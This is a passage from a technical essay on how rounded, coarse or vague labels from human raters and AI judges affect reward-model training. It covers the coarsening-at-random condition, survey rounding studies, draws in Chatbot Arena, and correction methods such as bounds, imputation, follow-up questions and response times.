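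Because a person's rounding habit persists, their other answers help show which multiples they round to. Suppose someone answers 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about personal finances. Giustinelli and colleagues infer that this person rounds to fives near the ends of the scale and to tens in the centre, and so interpret the 5 as 2.5 to 7.5 and the 30 as 25 to 35. Giustinelli and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't assume that the coarsening is ignorable. A developer could do the same with ratings, but only if the dataset records which rater gave each label.

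### What people mean by a round number

Some round numbers can be exact answers, so treating every one as an interval would also be a mistake. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) analysed 2,972 German households that had divided 100 percentage points among possible ranges of inflation. Of these households, 92% used only multiples of five, and 71% used only multiples of ten. The survey then asked people who had given round numbers for their main reason, and 2,174 answered. Of those, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, which was the most common reason, while 24% said they wanted to simplify their answer and 14% said they were uncertain.

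I'm cautious about treating the labels from the 41% as exact, even though their own account implies it, because someone who says 20% may never have considered whether 19% would be better. The task also encouraged round numbers, because the percentages had to add up to 100. When the same households forecast inflation as a single number, only 11% gave a multiple of five.

Surveys can also find out what a round number means by asking for a finer answer. Giustinelli (2022), in *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, reports questions from the 2016 HRS that did this. A sample of 1,255 people without dementia gave the percent chance that they would develop it. Interviewers then asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and invited those who had rounded to give a more exact number or a range.

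About 35% called their first answer exact, 14% replaced it with a precise number, and 47% gave a range, including a few who gave one from the start. The median range was 20 points wide. Among people who first said 0, 73% called the answer exact, compared with 28% of those who first said 50. In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, Gouret (2016) also concludes that most answers of 50 are grossly rounded.

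The second answers also cast doubt on an assumption more basic than CAR, which is that the reported set contains the exact judgement, as Heitjan and Rubin's model requires. About 30% of the people who gave a range chose one that excluded their first number. If someone says 50 and then gives a range of 20 to 40, rounding to the nearest ten can't explain the first answer. First answers also tended to be too high when the second answer was small, and too low when it was large. The follow-up question may have made people reconsider, in which case the second answer is a new judgement rather than a finer report of the old one.

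### Grades and private scales in preference data

Preference datasets rarely include such follow-up questions, so the evidence about raters is less direct. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45% of the averaged labels were stronger than "slightly better". Stronger labels tended to go with larger gaps between the two responses' separate helpfulness grades. The gap was one point in 58% of pairs labeled "slightly better", and three or four points in 93% of pairs with the strongest labels. We'd expect this pattern if raters move from one label to the next at roughly consistent thresholds.

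The response shown second won slightly more often than the one shown first, in 41.6% of comparisons against 36.5%. Most of this gap came from "slightly better" labels, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of comparisons and the first in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues note that raters might favour the response they read last, or that stronger models might have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness grades have a similar imbalance, which fits either explanation.

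Individual raters agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily, was 0.49 for the raw preferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.84 after the team filtered out outlying labels and the most disputed pairs. Filtering probably makes the labels better for training, but it discards information about the coarsening mechanism. If one rater says "much better" whenever others say "slightly better", filtering tends to drop that rater's labels as outliers, although an analyst could have used them to estimate the rater's thresholds.

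Thresholds may also move over time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* draws on earlier research showing that people adjust their internal standards, and its training method lets rating categories split and merge as a simulated robot improves. Suppose a rater at first calls performances above 60 "good", but after watching better ones uses the label only for those above 75. At any given time the rater's labels are fixed buckets, which satisfy CAR. An analyst introduces error by assuming that "good" always means "above 60". The paper's user study also found substantial variation between participants, so using one set of thresholds for everyone would probably be wrong too.

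### Draws between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a query, read answers from two anonymous language models and pick a winner or declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 160,000 of these comparisons from three datasets and found that 30% to 40% of the comparisons were draws. Most rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together, but Tang and colleagues doubted this interpretation.

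They went through the comparisons in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions improved, even though the test still included draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. On search queries, for example, the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry system rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

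They also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for queries that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the tenth of pairings with the largest gap.

The link with easy, objective queries is good evidence that draws vary with the item. The weak link with ratings is less informative, because a statistical model in which draws do mean near-equality can also predict it. In an ordered logit where equally good models draw 35% of the time, a 100-point lead on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, lowers the predicted share of draws only to 33%, a relative drop of about 7%. With a lead that size, users would prefer the stronger model 64% of the time if they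 couldn't declare a draw. The weak link would count against near-equality only if the rating gaps in the data were much larger than 100 points.

A draw also means something different for a reward model than for a ranking of chatbots. If a strong and a weak chatbot both correctly name the capital of France, the user is right to declare a draw. That draw is little evidence of which chatbot is better overall, so ignoring it may improve a ranking. But a reward model scores individual responses, and the draw is good evidence that these two responses should get similar scores. The findings therefore don't justify removing draws from reward model training data.

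They also don't show whether draws meet CAR. To test whether draws depend on the judgement as well as the query, researchers would need many people to judge the same two answers to the same query, and a finer measure of what each person thought.

### Raters without a settled judgement

All of this assumes that the rater has an exact judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research into non-attitudes, which are answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion. They looked for similar behaviour among raters in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' judgements of how harmful various prompts are.

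They looked for cases where the same person had scored two very similar items, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

In PRISM, the median annotator's inconsistency rate was far higher than the overall rate. Annotators with low rates must have supplied most of the pairs, so the median may depend on people who supplied only a few pairs each.

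The overall rate for PluriHarms probably overstates the inconsistency, because its 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. Even for the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

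PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which one annotator scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent repeats, attributing 25 (57%) to non-attitudes and 14 (32%) to preferences that people construct on the spot. In one example of the latter, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

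These percentages describe only inconsistent repeats, because the selection left out everyone who gave similar scores each time. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. Some repeats may not be true repeats, because the same words can deserve different scores in different conversations. One of the examples, an offer to change the topic, came up in a discussion of slavery.

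In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. If both halves rated similar numbers of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

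Part of this relationship may be an artefact of the scale. An annotator who puts most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters will tend to look reliable. Filtering out inconsistent raters might then remove lenient raters as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

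CAR requires an exact judgement behind each rating, so it is unclear what the condition refers to when an annotator has no stable judgement. Take the annotator who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100. We could treat each score as the exact judgement at that moment. The labels are then precise and CAR holds trivially, but the reward model learns from passing impressions. We could instead define the exact judgement as the annotator's long-run average, perhaps around 53. The scores of 10 and 100 are then errors rather than coarse reports, and CAR doesn't cover errors. If the annotator had no judgement at all, CAR is neither true nor false.

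Treating the judgement as momentary is often reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible. But the reward model can't distinguish a weak preference from a mixture of strong preferences and guesses. Suppose a fifth of raters have no opinion and choose at random, and 80% of the rest prefer A. A then gets 74% of the votes, and the fitted Bradley-Terry difference is 1.05, instead of the 1.39 it would be if only raters with an opinion voted.

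### AI judges

Language models that rate responses also produce coarse and unstable labels. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models each score individual responses ten times, with some randomness in how they chose their output. The most stable models gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties.

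The judges rated the same responses on a five-point and a ten-point scale, so we can check whether the finer scale adds information. The table shows how two of the judges ordered pairs of responses, compared with GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge and scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, five points | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, ten points | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
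| InternLM 20B, five points | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM 20B, ten points | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With Llama, the ten-point scale reduced ties by 15.4 percentage points, and a net 72% of the broken ties matched GPT-4's preference, so the coarse scale had been hiding real distinctions. With InternLM, the broken ties split about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing with GPT-4. A tie on the coarse scale can therefore mean either that the scale is too crude or that the judge can't tell the responses apart.

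Developers can read the probability that an AI judge assigns to each score, which they can't do with a human rater, so they can get finer scores from the judge without changing the scale. If a judge has a 60% chance of writing 8 and a 40% chance of writing 9, the weighted score is 8.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that these weighted scores did at least as well as ordinary ten-point scores at picking the better of two responses.

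Newer models are more reliable, at least on simple rating tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on about 1,000 sentences that people had rated for sentiment or toxicity from 1 to 7. Once converted to that seven-point range, the models' ratings differed from the human average by 0.44 points per sentence when they used a 0–1 or 0–100 scale, and by 0.55 when they used 1 to 7 or −3 to 3.

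The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 both have seven whole numbers, but judges using the second overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint of the scale. Labels can therefore move the thresholds between ratings, so an analyst can't assume that two scales with the same number of points divide judgements in the same way.

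Comparing two responses side by side can have the opposite problem. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie, including ties between two poor responses, in only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the opposite winner from the human user 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checked which facts each response contained. A judge that rarely declares ties may be guessing when the responses are close, rather than detecting a real difference.

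### How to test the condition directly

Researchers could test CAR on preference data by having the same raters judge the same pairs of responses on a coarse scale and a fine one. In one session, raters would choose among "A is better", "B is better" and "can't decide". In another, they would mark how much better one response is on a scale with many points. Half of the raters would start with the fine scale, and the sessions would be far enough apart for all raters to forget their earlier answers.

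The analyst would then sort the comparisons by the fine judgement. If "can't decide" is meant to cover every possible judgement, CAR requires raters to choose it equally often whether they favoured A or B, and whether the gap was large or small. The analyst would check this separately for each pair, or adjust for the pair. If the label covers only small gaps, the analyst would compare only the judgements within that range.

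HelpSteer2 has part of this design, but Wang and colleagues report the relationship between grades and preferences only for averaged labels, so their results don't show whether equal grades are more likely to hide some preferences than others. The HRS questions on dementia come closer because they collected a coarse answer and then a finer one from the same person. However, they relied on people to say that they had rounded, and nearly half of the respondents gave a range instead of an exact value.

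A basic version of the test would be fairly small. Suppose raters who favour A choose "can't decide" 30% of the time, and raters who favour B do so 20% of the time. About 290 comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Inconsistent raters would increase the number needed. If a fifth of the fine judgements in each group belonged in the other, the observed rates would be 28% and 22%, and the test would need about 810 comparisons per group. Researchers could estimate how inconsistent the raters are by collecting some of the fine judgements twice.

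## Estimating preferences when the condition fails

When coarsening at random (CAR) fails, a developer needs either a different assumption about the raters or more information from them. The earlier example helps compare these options. Of its 1,000 raters, 30% said "worse", 2% said "equal", 35% said "better" and 33% said "equal or better". The true shares were 20% for "equal" and 50% for "better", but the face-value estimates were 4% and 66%.

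### Bounds without an assumption about vagueness

If an analyst assumes only that each rater's exact judgement lies in the reported set, the 33% who were vague might all have thought "equal" or all have thought "better". The share who thought "better" therefore lies between 35% and 68%.

In *Testing of coarsening mechanisms*, Plass, Cattaneo and colleagues calculate bounds this way for survey data. The CAR estimate always lies within the bounds, so the labels alone can't refute CAR.

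Wide bounds can still show which of two responses raters prefer. Here at least 35% of raters think the new response is better and only 30% think it is worse. Under the 1967 tie model, the reward difference is between 0.11 and 0.80, and the true value is 0.42. But when most raters who gave vague labels thought "better", as in the earlier example with rates of 30% and 90%, the share for "better" could be anywhere from 5% to 56%, so we can't tell which response raters prefer.

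Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the two ends of the range more precise without bringing them closer together. Additional assumptions can narrow the range:

- If raters who think "equal" are at least as likely to be vague as those who think "better", the share for "better" is at most 66%.
- If no more than 90% of raters who think "equal" are vague, the share for "better" is at least 50%.

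The lower bound is sensitive to the limit set in the second assumption. Raising that limit from 90% to 95% moves the bound back to 35%, because so few raters gave an exact "equal". An analyst should therefore report the range under several limits.

Bounds are awkward to use in training, since a reward model needs one loss for each label. A developer could train one model with every vague label set to "equal" and another with every vague label set to "better", then see which rankings change. This comparison would miss cases where the vague labels mean "better" for long responses and "equal" for short ones.

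### Subgroup independence

Plass and colleagues contrast CAR with subgroup independence, which requires raters with the same judgement to be equally likely to give each label, whatever group they belong to. If $X$ is the judgement, $R$ the report and $Z$ the group, both assumptions restrict

$$P(R = A \mid X = x, Z = z).$$

Under CAR, this probability doesn't depend on $x$ within the set $A$. Under subgroup independence, it doesn't depend on $z$.

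Subgroup independence can let us correct a bias that we couldn't detect with the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, raters who favoured a long answer said so 90% of the time and those who favoured a short one did so 60% of the time. Otherwise, they answered "undecided". We can treat each pair of responses as a group and consider two pairs that each contain a long and a short answer.

| | Named the long answer | Named the short answer | Undecided | CAR estimate for the long answer | True share for the long answer |
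|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Second pair | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% | 80% |

Let $c_L$ and $c_S$ be the unknown probabilities that raters who favour the long and short answers say so. If these are the same for both pairs, then

$$\frac{45}{c_L} + \frac{30}{c_S} = 100, \qquad \frac{72}{c_L} + \frac{12}{c_S} = 100.$$

The solution is $c_L = 0.9$ and $c_S = 0.6$, which gives the true shares. Ten such pairs would give ten equations for two unknowns, so the analyst could also check whether the same rates fit every pair.

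The method needs pairs with different true shares, because otherwise the equations are identical. But such pairs may violate the assumption. Raters who favour the long answer in the second pair probably favour it more strongly on average, so they may be less likely to answer "undecided".

Plass and colleagues show that data can contradict subgroup independence even without a model of how common each judgement is. They studied whether income was below €1,000 among 605 respondents to a German survey. Among the 518 who did not receive a particular unemployment benefit, 38 reported an income below €1,000, 385 reported a higher one and 95 gave no usable answer. Among the 87 who received it, the numbers were 36, 42 and 9.

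Solving the equations for these counts gives a non-response rate of 20% for people with higher incomes and −4% for those with lower incomes. A negative rate is impossible, so the assumption doesn't fit perfectly, but the evidence against it is slight, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.93. The estimated shares below €1,000 are 7% without the benefit and 40% with it. The paper prints 42% for the group without the benefit, but its formula and counts give 7%. Under CAR, the estimates are 9% and 46%.

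### Modelling how people round

For rounded scores, an analyst can model the scores and the rounding together. Heitjan and Rubin (1990) did this for the ages of Tanzanian children in *Inference from coarse data via multiple imputation with application to age heaping*. According to *12.3 Other applications* in Stef van Buuren's online textbook on imputation, the amount of misreporting increased with the children's age.

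Multiple imputation replaces each uncertain value with a plausible exact one, and does so several times to show how much the results depend on the replacements. Heitjan and Rubin compared a simple model with one that related a child's true age to the reported age, sex and body measurements.

Drechsler and Kiesl (2014), in *Beat the Heap*, use a related method for household incomes. It works as follows:

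1. Choose a model for exact incomes. They use a log-normal distribution whose centre depends on characteristics such as household size.
2. Choose a model for rounding. Each person has an unobserved tendency to round, which can depend on income. Thresholds on this tendency determine whether the person rounds to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 euros.
3. Fit both models together, adding up the probabilities of all the ways each answer could have arisen. An answer of €850 could be an income from €849.50 to €850.50 rounded to the nearest euro, or one from €825 to €875 rounded to the nearest 50.
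4. Draw plausible values for the model's parameters, then draw an income and a rounding tendency for each person. Keep the draw if rounding that income produces the reported figure, and otherwise draw again.
5. Repeat step 4 to create several completed datasets. Analyse each one as if its values were exact, average the results, and add the variation between datasets to the usual sampling error.

The same steps would work for rounded ratings. In the earlier example, where half the raters rounded their whole-number scores to the nearest ten, an answer of "50" had an 18% chance of being an exact 50 and a 9% chance of being each of the other nine scores from 45 to 54. Imputation would replace the 50s with scores drawn in these proportions. A real application would also have to estimate how many raters round, preferably using each rater's other scores.

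Drechsler and Kiesl tested their method by drawing 1,000 samples from an artificial population with a poverty rate of 18.46%.

| Treatment of incomes | Average estimated poverty rate | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact incomes | 18.44% | 95.3% |
| Rounded incomes treated as exact | 19.20% | 67.4% |
| Imputation assuming the coarsest possible rounding | 18.02% | 92.5% |
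| Imputation with a model of rounding | 18.52% | 97.6% |

Treating every round number as a wide interval overcorrected the error, while modelling the rounding nearly removed it. The test favoured the method because it used the same kinds of model that had generated the data. On one wave of the real survey, Drechsler and Kiesl rounded the imputed incomes again using their fitted model. Of the resulting incomes, 46.6% were multiples of 100 but not of 500, compared with 37.3% of the original answers, so the model had not fully captured how people rounded.

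### When rounding changes the conclusion

Whether the correction matters depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (Bertarelli and Gardini, 2026) applies a similar method to Italian survey data on smoking. The model allows for rounding to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 cigarettes, with coarser rounding more likely among heavier smokers.

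The correction barely changed daily smokers' estimated average number of cigarettes a day, from 11.80 to 11.83, but it cut the estimated share who smoked at least 20 from 23% to 12%. Errors in both directions mostly cancel in an average, whereas many people who report exactly 20 may smoke slightly fewer and so be wrongly counted in that share. A developer would face the same problem with a rule that accepts responses scoring at least 80.

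Part of the fall comes from modeling consumption as continuous. Even for someone who rounds only to the nearest cigarette, the model treats "20" as anything from 19.5 to 20.5, so about half of that range is below the limit. This is reasonable for a daily average, but it would be wrong for a rater who means exactly 80.

Bertarelli and Gardini also ran simulations with known consumption. When heavier smokers were more likely to round coarsely, treating the answers as exact overstated the share of heavy smokers by 74% of its true value. When rounding was unrelated to consumption, the error was still 35%. Their method brought the average error close to zero in both cases, even with a simplified model of consumption. So even under CAR, the analyst has to account for the set of values behind each rounded score rather than treat the score as exact.

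Some people misremember their counts as well as rounding them. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (Crawford, Weiss and Suchard, 2015) points out that if a model allows only rounding to the nearest five, an answer of 35 must mean a true count of 33 to 37. Crawford, Weiss and Suchard want to allow larger errors, and also answers that are only close to a round number, such as 99 from someone whose true count is 93.

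Their model treats the answer as the end of a random walk that starts at the true count. From a count of $k$, the rates of moving up and down by one are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{up} &= \theta_{\text{disp}}(1+k) + \theta_{\text{heap}}(k \bmod 5), \\
\text{down} &= \theta_{\text{disp}}\,k + \theta_{\text{heap}}(-k \bmod 5).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta_{\text{disp}}$ controls misremembering and $\theta_{\text{heap}}$ controls the pull towards multiples of five. At 49, the pull towards 50 is four times as strong as the pull towards 45. Misremembering grows with the count, which makes sense for numbers of sexual partners but probably not for ratings. A rating model would also need an upper limit. The general idea is still useful, because about 30% of people who gave a range in the dementia survey excluded their own first answer.

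The main weakness of all these models is that different assumptions about rounding can fit the data equally well. Heitjan and Rubin found that their conclusions depended heavily on whether they assumed people always rounded ages or sometimes truncated them, and they couldn't determine from their diagnostics which assumption was right. If raters round to the nearest ten, a "50" covers scores from 45 to 54. If they drop the last digit, it covers 50 to 59, and the average is five points higher. Asking raters how they chose their scores might settle this more reliably than fitting a more elaborate model.

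### Asking vague raters again

A developer can ask a random sample of the vague raters for an exact answer instead of guessing what they meant. In the "equal or better" example, asking all 330 vague raters would show that 180 meant "equal" and 150 meant "better". Adding these to the exact answers gives the true shares, 20% for "equal" and 50% for "better".

Following up a random sample of 100 of them would be nearly as good. The standard error of the share for "better" would be about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 raters had given exact answers. Random selection matters because raters who volunteer a more exact answer may differ from those who don't.

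If some of the selected raters refuse to answer, the analyst can use bounds for them. With a 20% refusal rate, the range for "better" would be about 7 percentage points wide instead of 33. Refusals are a concern because 17% of the 605 respondents in the German income survey gave no usable answer.

The follow-up can also correct labels on pairs that the developer didn't ask about again. It shows that 90% of raters who think "equal" and 30% of those who think "better" give the vague label. A reward model that predicts these judgements can therefore use the loss

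$$-\log\bigl[0.9\,P(\text{equal}) + 0.3\,P(\text{better})\bigr]$$

for every "equal or better" label. This assumes that the two rates are the same for all pairs, which is subgroup independence again. A larger follow-up could estimate separate rates for different kinds of prompts.

Asking raters again works only if they still hold the judgement that led to their first answer. A second question may prompt them to reconsider, as the dementia survey suggests. The follow-up should also let raters call the responses equal, since forcing them to pick a winner would introduce a new distortion.

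### Assigning scales at random

Developers can prevent some of these problems when they design the rating task. Suppose they randomly assign each rater a scale of three or seven grades and record the assignment. The scale is then independent of the rater's judgement, so the labels are coarsened completely at random (CCAR), as long as raters divide each scale at known points. Developers can then combine both kinds of label in one likelihood without a model of vagueness.

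The closest established practice seems to be the split questionnaire, which *12.3 Other applications* describes. Researchers divide a long questionnaire into shorter forms, so some answers are missing by design, and use imputation to analyse the results. This reduces precision by an amount that depends on how strongly the answers on different forms are related, but a larger sample can compensate.

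Random assignment can also be used to check the cut-offs. If the top three grades on the seven-grade scale correspond to the top grade on the three-grade scale, about the same share of raters should choose them. Suppose 400 raters use each scale, and the shares are 48% and 55%. The gap is about two standard errors, which would suggest that the two groups place the cut-off differently.

The design doesn't control rounding within a scale. Random assignment to a 101-point scale wouldn't achieve much if raters used only multiples of five, as 82% of respondents did in the American survey of older people. Raters have less room to round on a scale with seven described grades.

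Developers could also randomise whether raters may answer "undecided". In the first pair of long and short answers, 50% of the raters who had to choose would pick the long one, while 45% of those who could answer "undecided" would pick it. Dividing 45 by 50 gives the 90% commitment rate, and the same calculation for the short answer gives 60%. Unlike subgroup independence, this method allows the rates to differ between pairs, but it requires raters to pick their real favourite when forced to choose. It would fail if those with no favourite chose the longer answer.

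### Using response times

Response times may show how strongly a rater prefers the chosen answer, even when the label gives only the winner. The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues groups comparisons, such as by rater, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest response. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to those answered faster.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which builds up the probability of a ranking one choice at a time. Each comparison has a score $s$, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A fixed score of 0 goes at the end of the ranking, so that the model also learns which response won. For a faster comparison with score $s_1$ and a slower one with score $s_2$, the probability of the observed ranking is

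$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

If $s_1 = 1.7$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, this probability is 42%. If the scores are swapped, it is 17%, so training favours giving the faster choice the larger difference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, so a developer can include comparisons with no response time.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, shuffling the response times removed their method's advantage over Bradley-Terry, which confirms that the method was using the information in them. They also report better sample efficiency in language modelling, using agreement between annotators instead of response times, and in simulated control tasks, using a signal based on each episode's total reward. These results support learning from signals of preference strength, but they don't show how well human response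 times would work.

Raters take longer to compare long responses, and ResponseRank could treat the extra time as a sign of weak preference. Grouping comparisons by length as well as annotator would help. ResponseRank also doesn't correct for selective vagueness. If raters who favour short answers often say "undecided", their preferences will still be underrepresented among the named winners.

With a stronger assumption, response times can identify which response raters prefer on average, without assuming logistic noise. Let $v$ be a rater's exact judgement, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. Suppose the response time depends only on the size of $v$, and stronger preferences are always faster. The raters who choose A within two seconds are then those with $v$ above some value $x$, and those who choose B within two seconds have $v$ below $-x$. The average judgement is

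$$E[v] = \int_0^\infty \bigl[P(v > x) - P(v < -x)\bigr]\,dx.$$

If more raters choose A than B within every time limit, and this isn't just a tie throughout, the average must favour A.

A majority for A doesn't guarantee that the average preference favours A. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, but only 10 of A's supporters answer within two seconds, compared with 20 of B's. Faster answers may reflect stronger preferences, so the average could favour B. This inference requires the relationship between response time and preference strength to be the same in both groups, though the analyst doesn't need to know its exact form. Ordinary differences in reading speed could easily violate this requirement.

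### Choosing a cautious interpretation

If none of these options is available, an analyst can interpret the labels in a way that limits the error an unknown coarsening mechanism can cause. *Robust Probability Updating* treats the problem as a game. One player coarsens each value in a way that makes it hard to predict, and the other tries to predict the value from the resulting set. The second player's best strategy limits the average loss whatever the mechanism is.

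Consider again the form that offers only "equal or better" and "worse or equal". Suppose the true shares are known to be 30% worse, 20% equal and 50% better. The ordinary calculation gives "equal" a probability of 29% after the first label and 40% after the second. The worst-case rule gives it 20% after either label.

The worst-case rule works because the loss is the same whichever label a rater who thinks "equal" chooses, so the mechanism can't change the average loss. With logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the average is always 0.50. With the ordinary calculation, it ranges from 0.50 to 0.57, depending on which label the raters who think "equal" choose.

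The paper calls the condition behind this rule reverse coarsening at random. It requires a value to have the same probability given each set the first player uses that contains it. In some problems, the best prediction also depends on how the analyst measures loss.

The rule requires the analyst to know how common each judgement is, which is usually what a reward model is supposed to learn. The rule could help interpret individual labels after a follow-up study has estimated the population shares, but it can't recover those shares from vague labels.

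### Choosing the most convenient label

The infimum loss takes the opposite approach and gives the model the benefit of the doubt. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, define it for a prediction $z$ and a reported set $S$ as

$$L(z, S) = \inf_{y \in S} \ell(z, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. The model pays only for its distance from the closest label in the set. If it predicts "better" and the rater said "equal or better", the loss is zero.

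This is equivalent to choosing the explanation in which the exact labels are as predictable as possible. *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates* (Cabannes, Bach and Rudi, 2021) gives the example of an image that half of the labels describe as "feline" and half as "orange with black stripes". The simplest explanation is that the image shows a tiger, though a mixture of cats, lions and striped orange cars could also produce those labels.

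The 2020 paper proves that the method recovers the best prediction if, for each item, the correct answer is the only label that belongs to every reported set. This is much like the earlier condition on ambiguity degree. The 2021 paper shows that, under this condition, the error can fall exponentially as the amount of data grows. For example, if a wrong label appears in each set with probability 90%, its chance of appearing in all of 50 independent sets is 0.5%.

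Raters with different preferences don't meet this condition. In the "equal or better" example, minimizing the infimum loss still gives "better" if all errors are weighted equally, but it does so by assigning all the vague labels to "better". The implied share for "better" is 68%, which is the upper bound and further from the true 50% than the CAR estimate.

Minimizing the infimum loss can give the wrong answer when most raters who give vague labels think the new response is better. In the earlier example with rates of 30% and 90%, the labels were 30% "worse", 14% "equal", 5% "better" and 51% "equal or better". Predicting "equal" conflicts with 35% of these labels, and predicting "better" conflicts with 44%. The method therefore predicts "equal", although only 20% of raters think the responses are equal and 50% think the new one is better.
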